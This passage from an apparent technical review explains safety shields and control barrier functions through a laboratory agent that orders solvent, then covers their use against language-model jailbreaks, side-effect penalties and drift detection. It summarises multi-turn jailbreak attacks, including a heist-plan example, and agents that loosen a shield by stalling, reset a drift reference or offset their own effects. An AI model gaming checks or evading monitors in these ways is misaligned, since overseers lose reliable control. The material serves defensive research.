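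A third approach is to decide in advance which risks to permit. For example, the laboratory could permit the shortcut with the first supplier but never with the second. Heck and colleagues call such a shield *saturated* when it can't permit any more without becoming unsafe. To build towards one, they start with the strictest shield and go through a log of past choices, adding each choice to the permitted set only if the worst agent the shield would then allow still meets the limit. The resulting shields were safe and much more permissive than the pessimistic shield, but building them can require very large logs.

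The shield can also learn from its own runs, as long as it changes only between runs. If it could add permissions during a run, it would permit the shortcut with whichever supplier the coin selected, and every run would end in a spill.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TEMPESTPY, a software library that connects shields to standard training software. The user supplies a model, a rule and a risk threshold. The library calculates the risk of every action in every state and permits those at or below the threshold. If no action in a state meets the threshold, it permits the least risky ones. In one test, an agent had to cross slippery ground beside lava. With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the shielded agent earned high rewards early in training and had only a few accidents, while an agent without a shield kept slipping into the lava throughout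 training.

As the delivery example shows, a non-zero threshold on each decision does not bound the risk of a whole run, although Pranger and Könighofer describe the threshold as a formal guarantee. A threshold of zero avoids this problem if the agent starts in a state from which it can avoid all risk. They used that threshold in a second test, where the model treated every possible move by an adversary as hostile. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach its goal and kept avoiding the adversary, while the unshielded agent kept getting caught.

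### Calculating the shield while the agent works

The shields described so far require calculations for every state before the agent starts. In *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020) note that this work grows exponentially with the number of variables, although the agent may visit only a few of the states. They calculate risks during the run instead. For example, a robot in a corridor has no decision to make until it reaches the end. While it moves, the computer works out which situations it could meet there, including where other robots might be by then, and how risky each action would be. In tests on a two-player version of the game *Snake*, they found that this method could calculate shields efficiently during play.

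An agent that orders solvent only on Mondays would leave plenty of time for this. If the store holds 60 litres after one Monday's order, and the only change is a return of up to 3 litres a day, it will hold between 60 and 81 litres the next Monday. The computer then has to prepare decisions for 22 stock levels instead of 101. It still has to look far enough beyond that Monday to detect any problem the next order could cause.

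### Numeric rules and changing rules

A table of states works if orders are in whole litres, but not if they can be any amount. Rodríguez and colleagues replace each numeric comparison in a rule with a true-or-false variable and add a formula that records which combinations are possible. For example, "more than 90 litres" and "less than 50 litres" can't both be true. The computer then solves the game for these variables. During the run, a program called a solver turns a safe combination back into a number.

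In one example, an input below 10 requires the next output to be above 9, and an input of at least 10 requires the current output to be no larger than the input. If the inputs are 5 and then 10, the only acceptable whole number for the second output is 10. If the controller proposes 11, the shield changes it to 10. The method can also look for the safe value closest to the proposed one, so it could reduce an order for 10 litres to 7 instead of cancelling it.

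On 13 specifications from earlier work, the new shields took an average of 0.157 milliseconds to produce a numeric output, compared with 0.557 for the previous method. Finding the closest safe value raised the average only to about 0.17 milliseconds.

Corsi and colleagues handle rules that change while the agent is working. They calculate a separate shield for each simple rule in advance and combine the relevant ones when needed. Allowing only the actions that all the relevant shields permit isn't enough, because sometimes there are no such actions. Suppose that, in the returns game with disposal of up to 5 litres, the waste contractor stops collecting at weekends. The storage shield allows Saturday to begin with 97 litres. If staff then return 3 litres, the storage shield requires a disposal, which the weekend rule forbids.

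The computer must therefore run the deletion procedure again on the combined shield. The highest safe morning stock then falls to 91 litres on Saturday and 94 on Sunday. Because the agent can remove only 5 litres a day, the limit also falls to 95 on Thursday and 93 on Friday. This second run is faster than starting from scratch because the separate shields have already ruled out many actions.

Corsi and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that could see only nearby obstacles. On their coarsest grid, the visible area had 400 cells, so a separate shield for every possible arrangement of obstacles would have required solving 2⁴⁰⁰ games. They instead prepared one shield per cell, which took about 3 minutes on this grid and 19 minutes on the finest. Combining these shields took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step on average, up to five times faster than calculating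 each new shield from scratch.

The robot never hit anything. Its shield treated everything beyond its view as an obstacle, and whenever a new shield had no safe action for the robot's position, the robot kept using the old one. This works because the obstacles don't move. A change in a laboratory's rules can be harder to handle. If the storage limit drops from 100 litres to 80 while the store holds 90, the old shield doesn't enforce the new limit, and the current state is outside the new shield's winning region.

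### Too many states, or too few safe ones

The basic deletion procedure has to consider every state, including all 10.5 billion combinations of totals in the earlier example of five chemicals with separate caps. TEMPESTPY stores every state individually, which limits it to small models, as Pranger and Könighofer acknowledge.

The best way to shrink the model is to leave out whatever doesn't affect safety. Jansen and colleagues reduced the model of a typical *Pac-Man* maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹² by ignoring which dots the player had eaten. They then considered each ghost separately and solved many smaller models of about a million states. Even so, the largest maze took nearly six hours on one processor core.

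The laboratory could likewise solve a separate game for each chemical, with 505 states in all, but this works only if the chemicals are independent. Suppose staff return up to 3 litres of each of two solvents every day, and the agent can dispose of at most 5 litres a day in total. Either solvent alone is safe at 97 litres or less. With both, the total can grow by a litre a day even when the agent disposes of as much as it can, so no pair of stocks is safe for ever.

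Rodríguez and colleagues point out that no shield exists when the winning region is empty, as it is here. If the laboratory learns this before the agent starts work, it can increase its disposal capacity or relax the rule, but it should also check the model. The returns game lets staff bring back 3 litres every day forever, even if they never took any out. A better model would record the litres that staff have taken and not yet used, *ℓ*. Returns then move litres from *ℓ* to the stock *s* and leave the sum unchanged. A shield that keeps *s* + *ℓ* at or below 100 works without any disposal, provided that staff record what they take.

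A shield may also fail to exist because the designer asks too much of it. Bloem and colleagues wanted shields that hand control back within a fixed number of steps, *k*, after correcting an error. They showed that this can be impossible for every *k* even when the rule is easy to keep. Suppose the laboratory must order every day from only one of two suppliers and never switch. If the agent first tries to order from both, the shield has to remove one. The agent may then try to order from the removed supplier every day, and the shield has to correct it every time.

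A shield can also keep the rule but prevent useful work. In experiments by Corsi and colleagues, the robot sometimes got stuck, which they describe as a known issue with shields. Coarse models make this worse because the shield must guard against events that could never happen. Jansen and colleagues suggest lowering δ when the agent stops making progress and restoring it once progress resumes. This gets the agent moving again, but it also lets an agent loosen the limit by making no progress. They also suggest including the task in the specification, so that the designer looks for the best-performing behaviour among those that are safe enough.

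## Control barrier functions for quantities that build up

A shield is a table of safe states, which suits orders in whole litres. For quantities that vary smoothly, such as a tank level or the distance between two cars, engineers often use a formula instead. A *control barrier function*, *h*, gives each state a number that measures the remaining margin. The *safe set* is all states where *h* is at least 0, and the check limits how fast the margin may shrink. If a store holds *x* litres of solvent and the limit is 100 litres, the natural choice is *h* = 100 − *x*.

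Engineers have applied the method to cars, quadrotors and walking robots, and *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes its use on an F-16 jet.

### The barrier condition

The standard theory, which Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) survey in *Control Barrier Functions*, describes the world by a rate of change:

d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*

Here *u* is the input that the controller chooses, *f* describes what happens without any input, and *g* describes the effect of the input. The function *h* is a control barrier function if, in every state of a region that contains the safe set, some available input satisfies

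d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*)

The function α is strictly increasing, with α(0) = 0. It is often a constant times *h*, and the constant is then also called α. The condition lets the margin shrink quickly while it is large, but not at all once it reaches zero.

Suppose solvent flows into the store at *u* litres a day and nobody uses any. The margin 100 − *x* then shrinks at rate *u*, so the condition becomes *u* ≤ α(100 − *x*). With α = 0.1 per day, the agent may take in 4 litres a day when the store holds 60 litres, but only 1 litre a day when it holds 90. If the agent starts with an empty store and always takes the maximum, the store holds about 63 litres after 10 days, 86 after 20 and 95 after 30, approaching 100 litres without reaching it.

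Some older definitions required that the margin never shrink, which Ames and colleagues call stronger than necessary. That requirement would forbid the laboratory from ever buying more than it currently uses, even when its store is empty.

### Why the condition keeps the system safe

The main theorem says that a system that starts in the safe set stays there if the controller always chooses an input that satisfies the condition. It assumes that:

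- *h* has a continuous derivative, which is not zero anywhere on the edge of the safe set.
- The equation for d*x*/d*t* describes the system correctly, and *f* and *g* have no sudden jumps or infinitely steep slopes.
- The controller's output also varies smoothly enough with the state. (The technical requirement in both cases is *Lipschitz continuity*, which bounds the change in output by a fixed multiple of the change in state.)

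When α is a constant, the proof starts from the derivative of *e*^(α*t*)*h*, which is *e*^(α*t*)(d*h*/d*t* + α*h*). The condition keeps this at or above 0, so *e*^(α*t*)*h* never decreases, and *h* at time *t* is at least *h*(0)*e*^(−α*t*), which is never negative. For other choices of α, the proof uses a result Nagumo published in the 1940s, that a system stays in such a set exactly when *h* is not decreasing at any point on the edge. The barrier condition guarantees this because α(0) = 0.

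The same condition also brings the system back if it leaves the safe set. If the store holds 110 litres because of an error, *h* is −10, and with α = 0.1 the agent must remove at least 1 litre a day. The excess then halves about every seven days.

Ames and colleagues also state a converse. If the safe set is bounded and includes its edge, and some controller can keep the system inside it, then *h* satisfies the barrier condition there for some α. The method therefore doesn't rule out any such set. But the theorem doesn't help engineers find one when no controller can keep the system within their original limit.

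### Correcting an order as little as possible

A *safety filter* replaces the agent's proposed input with the closest one that satisfies the barrier condition. If the agent proposes *k*, the filter chooses *u* to minimise (*u* − *k*)² subject to the condition. This is a *quadratic program*, which computers solve quickly, and with a single condition and no limits on the input, a formula gives the answer. If the agent proposes 3 litres a day, the filter leaves that rate unchanged at 60 litres and reduces it to 1 litre a day at 90.

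The optimisation matters more when the agent makes several choices at once. Suppose two solvents share the 100-litre limit, the store holds 60 litres of them together, and the agent wants to order 4 litres a day of the first and 2 of the second. With α = 0.1, the two orders may total at most 4 litres a day. The closest permitted pair is 3 and 1, because the filter measures closeness only in litres and so cuts both orders equally. If an experiment needs 4 litres of the first solvent, cancelling the second order would be more useful. To get that result, the laboratory would have to give changes to the first order more weight.

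The filter can also have a goal that gives way to safety, such as the driver's chosen speed in a cruise-control example from Ames and colleagues. The barrier function is *h* = *D* − τ*v*, where *D* is the distance to the car ahead, *v* is the speed and τ is the minimum time gap. The controller may miss the chosen speed, at a penalty, but it must not violate the barrier condition. The researchers demonstrated the method on small wheeled robots, one of which stayed in its lane and kept a fixed time gap behind another.

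### Orders that arrive in steps

Solvent usually arrives in drums rather than as a steady flow. The discrete-time version of the condition compares the margin before and after each step:

*h*(*k* + 1) ≥ γ*h*(*k*), with γ between 0 and 1

For an order of *q* litres, this gives *q* ≤ (1 − γ)(100 − *x*). With γ = 0.9, the agent may order up to 4 litres when the total is 60 litres and up to 1 litre when it is 90, as before. With γ = 0, it may order up to 100 − *x* litres, so the ordinary check on the total is a special case of the barrier condition.

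A large γ can be impractical. If the supplier sells only 10-litre drums and γ is 0.9, the agent can add one drum to an empty store, but the condition then allows at most 9 more litres, so it can never buy a second. With γ = 0, it can buy all ten. A large γ is useful mainly when the agent can't immediately stop the stock from rising, or when the measurements may be slightly wrong.

The continuous condition doesn't always work for a controller that acts only at intervals. Suppose α is 2 per day and the controller sets the flow once a day. At 60 litres, the condition allows a flow of 80 litres a day, so the store could hold 140 litres by the next day. The 2023 survey *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* cites separate methods for controllers that update at intervals and for inputs that take effect late.

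### When the agent can only change the rate

Suppose the supplier delivers continuously at *v* litres a day, and the agent can change that rate by at most 1 litre per day each day. At 6 litres a day, the agent needs six days to stop the deliveries, during which 6²/2 = 18 litres arrive. It must therefore start slowing them by the time the stock reaches 82 litres.

The barrier *h* = 100 − *x* cannot guide the agent here. Its rate of change is −*v*, and the agent's present choice, the change in rate *a*, doesn't appear in that expression. Only the second derivative of *h* depends on *a*. Engineers say that *h* has *relative degree* two, and they use a *high-order* barrier function. The version that Ames and colleagues describe defines a second margin from the first:

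ν = d*h*/d*t* + *p*₁*h* = *p*₁(100 − *x*) − *v*

Keeping ν at or above 0 is the original barrier condition, with *p*₁ in place of α. The filter can enforce this by applying a barrier condition to ν as well, d*ν*/d*t* ≥ −*p*₂ν, because that condition does contain *a*:

*a* ≤ *p*₁*p*₂(100 − *x*) − (*p*₁ + *p*₂)*v*

If both margins are non-negative at the start and the agent always obeys this inequality, both stay non-negative. Walking robots need the same technique, because a motor changes the acceleration of a foot rather than its position. Ames and colleagues describe a simulated robot that had to step on stepping stones. The original rule applied only at the end of each step, so the engineers replaced it with one that applies throughout the step. The new rule kept the foot inside one circle and outside another, along a path that ended on the stone.

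The inequality may still require something the agent can't do. With *p*₁ = 1/3, a stock of 82 litres and a rate of 6, ν is 0, and the agent would have to cut the rate by 2 litres per day each day, twice what the supplier allows. With *p*₁ = 1/6 and *p*₂ = 1, the inequality never requires more than the agent can do at rates up to 6, but it makes the agent start slowing at 58 litres, much earlier than necessary.

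Ames and colleagues also describe a construction that builds the limit into *h*. The engineer chooses a fallback manoeuvre, such as braking as hard as possible, and defines *h* as the smallest margin that would occur if the system started that manoeuvre now. For the deliveries, this gives

*h* = 100 − *x* − *v*²/2

At 82 litres and a rate of 6, *h* is 0. With α = 1 per day, the agent may keep a rate of 6 until the stock reaches 76 litres and must then slow down, gradually at first. The filter never requires more than the supplier allows, because the fallback manoeuvre always satisfies the condition.

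### Budgets and accumulated exposure

An accumulator is added as a state variable with its own barrier. If *p* is the total purchased so far, the lifetime cap has the barrier 100 − *p*, which shrinks when the agent buys solvent but doesn't grow when staff use it. The agent must satisfy both this barrier and the stock barrier. If a laboratory has 30 litres in stock and has purchased 90, then with α = 0.1 the stock barrier allows 7 litres a day and the purchase barrier allows 1, so the agent may buy at most 1 litre that day.

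Sootla and colleagues add the remaining safety budget to the state, and this budget also has this form. A check that keeps it non-negative applies the discrete condition with γ = 0. For a cap of 60 litres over 30 days, the margin is 60 litres minus the total in that window.

Some totals keep rising after the agent stops acting. Suppose the laboratory limits fire risk by allowing a project 1,000 *litre-days* of solvent storage, where one litre-day is 1 litre stored for one day. With 50 litres in store, the total, *e*, rises by 50 a day even if the agent orders nothing. A check on new orders can't enforce this limit by itself, so the agent must also be able to dispose of solvent.

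If it can dispose of 5 litres a day, 50 litres take ten days to clear and add another 50²/(2 × 5) = 250 litre-days. The agent must therefore start clearing the store when the total reaches 750. The fallback construction gives the general barrier:

*h* = 1,000 − *e* − *x*²/10

This has the same form as the barrier for the delivery rate. In both cases, the last term is the amount that will still accumulate after the agent begins stopping. Limiting exposure therefore requires knowing the current stock as well as the running total, because the stock determines how fast the total rises.

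### Deadlines and temporal logic

The barriers so far keep a quantity within a fixed limit. A *time-varying* barrier function, *b*(*x*, *t*), describes a safe set that changes over time, so it can also enforce a deadline. Suppose an experiment requires the store to hold at least 40 litres at some point in the next ten days. In signal temporal logic, this is `F[0,10](x − 40 ≥ 0)`. If the store starts empty, one suitable barrier is *b* = *x* − 4*t*, which requires at least 4 litres after one day, 20 after five and 40 after ten.

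The barrier condition now accounts for the moving safe set, so it requires *u* − 4 ≥ −α*b*. An agent that is exactly on schedule must take in at least 4 litres a day. If it has 30 litres on day five, it is 10 litres ahead, and with α = 0.1 it may slow to 3 litres a day. The filter must be able to increase orders as well as reduce them since, as shown earlier, a check can't enforce a deadline just by refusing actions.

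Lindemann and Dimarogonas introduced this use of barrier functions in 2019. Their 2020 paper, *Barrier Function-based Collaborative Control of Multiple Robots under Signal Temporal Logic Tasks*, summarises the construction:

1. For "always" over an interval, *b* must be no greater than the rule's own margin throughout the interval.
2. For "eventually", *b* must be no greater than that margin at one chosen moment in the interval.
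3. For "until", *b* must cover one requirement up to a chosen moment and the other at that moment.
4. For "and", the method combines the barriers *b*₁, *b*₂ and so on into −(1/η) ln(*e*^(−η*b*₁) + *e*^(−η*b*₂) + …), a smooth function that never exceeds the smallest of them.

The smooth function makes the check slightly stricter. With η = 1, it combines two margins of 5 litres into one of about 4.3 litres, and a larger η brings the result closer to 5. A switch removes each barrier once its part of the task is over.

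The method allowed formulas with "and" but not "or", and it did not allow one temporal operator inside another. The 2020 paper extends the method to groups of robots that share tasks, and it reports an experiment with three wheeled robots. It also makes the safe sets shrink at a steady rate instead of exponentially, which shortens the calculations and makes a robot less likely to reach the limits of its motors.

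Buyukkocak, Aksaray and Yazıcıoğlu (2022) point out in *Control Barrier Functions with Actuation Constraints under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* that the 2019 method requires continuous progress on every unfinished task, which is impossible if the tasks conflict. Suppose that this month the laboratory must at some point hold 40 litres and at another point empty the store for an inspection. Any purchase towards the 40 litres leaves the store further from empty.

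They solve this by measuring the margin in time. The barrier is the time left minus the time the system would need to reach the target at full speed. If the agent can take in 8 litres a day, filling an empty store to 40 litres takes five days. With a ten-day deadline, the barrier starts at five days, so the agent can do something else first. For several tasks, the method looks for a feasible order and adds a second barrier for the remaining tasks. It allows some nesting and "or", but the main analysis assumes a system that can move in any direction up to a maximum speed.

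### Spatiotemporal tubes

Das, Choudhury and Jagtap (2025), in *Control Barrier Functions for the Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks*, extend barrier functions to formulas with any combination of nesting, "and" and "or". They first look for a *spatiotemporal tube*, a moving ball with centre *c*(*t*) and radius *r*(*t*), such that every path inside it satisfies the formula. The barrier function is then

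*b*(*x*, *t*) = 1 − ‖*x* − *c*(*t*)‖²/*r*(*t*)²

The barrier function is positive inside the tube and zero at the edge. Suppose the laboratory needs at least 40 litres for five consecutive days, starting within the next ten days, which is the nested formula `F[0,10] G[0,5](x ≥ 40)`. The centre of a tube with a radius of 5 litres could climb from 5 to 50 litres over ten days and then stay at 50 for five. Any stock level that remains in this tube satisfies the formula, because it is at least 45 litres during the last five days.

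To find a tube, the computer chooses coefficients for the equations that describe the tube's centre and radius. It can't check every point in a continuous tube, so it checks a finite sample. A bound on how fast the temporal logic formula's robustness can change between sample points then extends the result to the whole tube.

Das and colleagues tested the method on models of a wheeled robot and a quadrotor. The robot had to visit either of two areas between seconds 6 and 7, reach its goal between seconds 14 and 15, and avoid an obstacle throughout. The quadrotor had to circulate among three targets for 42 seconds and then return to its starting area. On two benchmark tasks with nested operators, the tube method took 0.4 to 0.5 seconds, while two methods that plan by optimisation took 46 to 101 seconds. The 2019 barrier method couldn't handle these tasks. On two simpler tasks, the barrier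 method took almost 4 seconds and the tube method about 0.4, but a method based on "funnels" was faster than both.

If a rule offers two ways to comply, the tube normally follows one of them, chosen in advance, and the filter then prevents the agent from using the other. The calculation also leaves out limits on the input. If the supplier can deliver only 3 litres a day, the stock can't keep up with the tube in the example, and the guarantee fails. Das and colleagues leave input limits and hardware tests to future work.

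### Barrier functions and shields on the same problem

In the returns game, staff return up to 3 litres each morning before the agent can dispose of up to 5, so the shield keeps the morning stock at or below 97 litres. The barrier 100 − *x* doesn't work there because it treats 98 litres as safe.

The fallback construction finds the right barrier without searching every state. The fallback manoeuvre is to dispose of as much as possible every day, and the model assumes worst-case returns. The stock then peaks at *x* + 3 on the first morning and falls by 2 litres a day afterwards, so *h* = 97 − *x*. If the agent can dispose of only 2 litres a day, the stock rises without limit under the same manoeuvre, so the construction, like the shield's calculation, finds no safe set.

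The two methods agree here because the fallback is the best possible manoeuvre. A poor fallback would make the safe set smaller than the winning region, so the filter would reject orders that a shield would allow.

| | Shield | Barrier function |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Possible next states for each action | Equation for how the state changes |
| Form of the rule | Automaton, including rules about order | Inequality on measured quantities |
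| Work in advance | Search through the states | Finding *h* and proving it valid |
| Work at each step | Table lookup | Small optimisation problem |

Barrier functions scale better than tables as the number of quantities grows, if the engineer already has a valid *h* for each quantity. Separate caps on five chemicals gave a table of 10.5 billion combinations, but barrier functions need only five formulas, one for each cap. These formulas can still conflict. In the earlier example of two solvents that share a disposal capacity of 5 litres a day, each barrier is valid alone, but together they can require 6 litres of disposal, so the optimisation problem has no solution. Engineers therefore have to check the barriers jointly, which can be as hard as solving the game.

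Finding *h* is the main difficulty. When there are only a few quantities, engineers can often derive it by hand from a fallback manoeuvre. Otherwise, a computer can simulate the manoeuvre from the current state, but it must also calculate how the result changes with each variable, which takes more computation as variables are added. If the equations are polynomials, software can search for a polynomial *h* and prove it valid by writing certain expressions as sums of squares. Ames and colleagues report that researchers found barriers for lane keeping and cruise control this way. Other researchers train a neural network to act as *h*, but a network that separates safe from unsafe examples may still fail the barrier condition in states outside its training data.

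Shields handle yes-or-no conditions more naturally than barrier functions do. The alarm rule has no margin that shrinks gradually, because the alarm is either on or off. An engineer could combine the methods, using an automaton to record the alarm's state and a barrier function to limit the stock.

### Barrier functions for language models

A barrier function gives a language-model agent the clearest protection when it applies to the physical effects of the agent's actions. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, describes filters that override or adjust a model's commands before a machine carries them out. The solvent filter works the same way. The theorem applies to the stock whichever model placed the order, as long as the equation for the stock is right.

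Other researchers have applied barrier functions to the text itself. In *CBF-LLM*, Miyaoka and Inoue (2024) filter each *token*, the word or part of a word that the model adds next. They developed the method further in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (2025), where they aimed to make the open model Llama 3 write positive text. A smaller model scores the text so far as positive, neutral or negative, and *h* is the positive score minus the larger of the other two. If the scores are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, *h* is 0.5, and with γ = 0.8 the filter removes every token that would bring *h* below 0.4. The remaining tokens keep their relative probabilities, and the researchers prove that this makes the smallest possible change by a standard measure.

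If the text starts with *h* at or above 0 and at least one token passes at every step, *h* never becomes negative. But the guarantee applies only to the classifier's score, and Miyaoka and Inoue point out that their classifier was trained on complete texts and may misjudge unfinished sentences.

Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada (2025), in *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, work inside the model instead. They treat the layers of a transformer, the usual network in language models, as moments in continuous time. A controller steers the internal representation of the first token, and *h* measures how far the last token is from a toxicity threshold. The first token affects the last only through the network's dynamics, so *h* has relative degree two, like the stock when the agent controls only the change in deliveries. They prove that a second-order barrier exists under certain conditions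 on the classifier and the network's weights, but leave the controller's design to others.

In *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) add a controller that keeps *h* above a chosen positive margin, and they test it in simulations of a small transformer. The margin can absorb a known error in the classifier. If the classifier's score is wrong by at most 0.05, a margin of 0.08 still leaves a margin of at least 0.03. They state that their guarantees concern the mathematical model and the score, "not […] the behaviour of a deployed LLM". The model leaves out the random choice of each token, among other things.

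In *BarrierSteer*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested barriers on the internal states of four complete language models. They trained neural networks to separate the states that occur during safe answers from those that occur during unsafe ones, and used these networks as barrier functions. When a state falls outside the learned safe set, their method moves it back towards the set. Across nine standard types of attack, the average success rate was between 6% and 51% without the method, depending on the model, and at most 1.3% with it. Against an attack that adapts to the defence, success rates ranged from 1.6% for Llama 2 to 53% for Gemma 2.

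Stronger correction made the models less useful. A larger α requires states outside the safe set to return to it faster. On the smallest model, raising α from 0.01 to 1 cut the adaptive attack's success rate from 25% to 3%, but it also raised refusals of harmless test prompts from 29% to 77% and lowered the score on a general-knowledge test from 56% to 38%. Even with α at 0.01, the model's score on a mathematics test was about half that of the original model. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee depends on whether the learned barriers capture what is unsafe, and that it covers the model's internal states rather than its text.

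These methods carry information across a conversation only through its text. In *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, Hu, Robey and Liu (2025) address attacks that spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking questions. They train one network to update a state of 768 numbers after each question, and another to predict from that state and the next question whether the answer will be unsafe. In one example, their filter allows five questions about heist films, then blocks a sixth that asks for a heist plan.

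This filter reduced the success rate of one multi-turn attack on GPT-4o from 60% to 3.5%. Two other attacks still succeeded 26% and 32.5% of the time, down from 56.5% and 72.5%. On an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the same setting reduced the general-knowledge score from 66% to 47% because the filter also blocked many harmless questions.

Hu and colleagues prove that a conversation stays safe if the barrier condition holds for the worst question an attacker could ask at each turn, but they trained the networks on examples from known attacks, with safety labels from another language model. The proof also assumes that the learned state describes the conversation correctly. There is a simple argument that the running total is a sufficient state for the solvent, but no such argument exists for the 768 numbers. Two conversations could have nearly the same state even though the next question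 is harmless in one and completes a dangerous set of instructions in the other.

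## Gradual drift and small risks that accumulate

A control barrier function keeps a quantity within a limit, but the quantity can still drift far from where it started. Suppose the laboratory lets the agent change the target stock by at most 1 litre a day. Without another limit, the target could move by 365 litres in a year. The storage limit of 100 litres stops it sooner, but from 40 litres, the agent can still add a litre every day for 50 days before the barrier 100 − *g*, with α = 0.1, slows it. After that, the target can keep rising towards 100 in smaller steps.

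A rule against drift therefore needs its own reference point, as in the earlier rule that keeps the target within 10 litres of its first value. If the first value is 40 litres, the barriers 50 − *g* and *g* − 30 can enforce the rule. The agent must not be able to reset the reference point, because it could then raise the target by 1 litre a day without ever breaking the rule.

### Choosing the baseline

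The target changes only when the agent changes it, so its starting value is a natural baseline. The stock also changes when staff use solvent or a drum leaks, so a check against its starting value flags changes the agent didn't cause.

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues studied this problem for agents that learn by trial and error. At each step, their agents lose reward in proportion to the distance between the current state and a baseline state. The researchers compared three baselines in small grid worlds.

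With the starting state as the baseline, agents interfered with what other people were doing. In one environment, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer, and the agent only has to walk to a goal square. Under two of the three distance measures, the agent learned to take the sushi off the belt, because the customer eating it would have been an irreversible change.

The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. It removes the incentive to interfere, since the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, but it can lead the agent to undo its own work. In a second world, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before the vase falls and breaks. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent rescued the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken without the agent. Krakovna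 and colleagues call this *offsetting*.

The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Agents with this baseline neither took the sushi nor broke the vase. To catch delayed effects, such as those of putting a vase on the belt, the method has to simulate what would happen later with and without the action. The baseline also depends on what "doing nothing" means. If the agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash that would spill the coffee in the car anyway, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling it.

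The table applies these baselines to a check that flags any difference of more than 10 litres in the solvent store.

| Baseline | Catches | Wrongly flags | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous value | Sudden changes | A large withdrawal by staff | Slow drift |
| Starting value | Slow drift, whatever its cause | Ordinary use by staff | Purchases that staff use up |
| No action since the start | The agent's total effect | A leak the agent repaired | Losses that would have happened anyway |
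| No action at the latest step | Sudden changes by the agent | A large order the laboratory wanted | Slow drift caused by the agent |

The stepwise baseline performed best in the experiments, but a check that uses it only to compare each change with a threshold misses slow drift, because it keeps no record of the changes that pass. Krakovna and colleagues, by contrast, subtract a penalty at every step, so the agent receives 365 small penalties for 365 small changes.

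An accumulator can add up the agent's own changes instead. If the agent's orders and the staff's withdrawals only add to and subtract from the stock, this sum equals the difference from the inaction baseline, so the agent can again offset its changes. An agent that saves 20 litres by repairing a leak could regain its allowance by pouring 20 litres away. Adding up the sizes of the changes, regardless of direction, removes that incentive. But then an agent that raises the target by a litre one day and lowers it by a litre the next uses up 365 litres of allowance in a year, even though the target is never more than a litre from where it started.

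### Detecting a small shift in noisy data

So far, the check has relied on exact measurements of each change. Suppose instead that every evening the laboratory compares the amount of solvent that left the store with the amount used in experiments. If nobody is stealing, the difference averages zero, but measurement errors give it a standard deviation of 2 litres. Somebody then starts taking 1 litre a day, which shifts the average difference by half a standard deviation.

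An alarm set to go off when a single day's difference exceeds 6 litres (three standard deviations) gives a false alarm about once in 741 days. After the theft begins, it takes 161 days on average to go off, by which time 161 litres have been stolen.

The *cumulative-sum test*, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the evidence from many days. If *y* is the day's difference in standard deviations, the test updates a sum *C*:

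*C*ₜ = max(0, *C*ₜ₋₁ + *y*ₜ − *k*)

The check raises an alarm when *C* exceeds a level *h*. The *allowance*, *k*, makes the sum tend to fall while nothing is wrong. Resetting negative sums to zero prevents a run of low readings from pulling the sum so low that it hides a later theft. The check needs to store only *C*, so it is another accumulator.

In *Statistical Process Control*, Bourazas (2026) recommends an allowance of half the shift the test should detect. This gives the shortest average delay in detecting that shift among all such tests with the same false-alarm rate. Here the allowance *k* is 0.25, so after the theft begins the sum rises by an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 a day. With an alarm level of 5, the delay is about 5/0.25 = 20 days. A more exact calculation gives 17 days, because the resets at zero also push the sum up.

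A higher alarm level reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay. The figures below come from tables published by the statistics company SAS.

| Alarm level | Average delay | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13 days | 77 days |
| 5 | 17 days | 142 days |
| 8 | 29 days | 737 days |
| 10 | 37 days | 2,072 days |

Raising the alarm level by one unit adds about four days to the detection delay but multiplies the time between false alarms by about 1.7. At a level of 8, the test raises false alarms about as often as the single-day alarm but detects the theft in 29 days instead of 161.

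A patient thief can still go undetected for longer by taking less. At half a litre a day, the theft equals the allowance, so the sum does not tend to rise. With an alarm level of 5, the alarm then takes 38 days on average to sound, and staff who are used to a false alarm every 142 days may dismiss it. The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent, follow a bell curve and average zero. A badly calibrated scale would violate the last assumption.

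This test also uses a baseline, a normal difference of zero. If the laboratory recalculated that baseline each month from recent readings, it would soon treat a steady theft as normal.

### Abrupt and protracted diversion of nuclear material

Nuclear inspectors face the same problem with higher stakes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Its safeguards glossary defines a *significant quantity* as the approximate amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium, this is 8 kilograms.

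In an *abrupt diversion*, a country removes a significant quantity of nuclear material in a single action. In a *protracted diversion*, it removes small amounts that add up to a significant quantity over a *material balance period*, the time between two full stocktakes. If that period is a year, removing 22 grams of plutonium a day is enough.

Inspectors can find an abrupt diversion by verifying the inventory between stocktakes. These checks have to be frequent because a country could turn plutonium metal into weapon components in an estimated 7 to 10 days, though it would need one to three months if the plutonium were still in spent fuel. To find a protracted diversion, inspectors evaluate the material balance over the whole period. In plants that handle loose material such as powders or liquids, a country may try to hide the removals in the "material unaccounted for", the gap between the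 recorded and measured amounts.

The IAEA's inspection criteria therefore set two goals for each facility. The first is to establish that nobody has diverted a significant quantity over the balance period, and the second is to rule out abrupt diversions during the year. The first goal alone has the same weakness as a cap per calendar month, because someone could take 7 kilograms in each of two successive periods, staying below the threshold both times, and end up with 14 kilograms.

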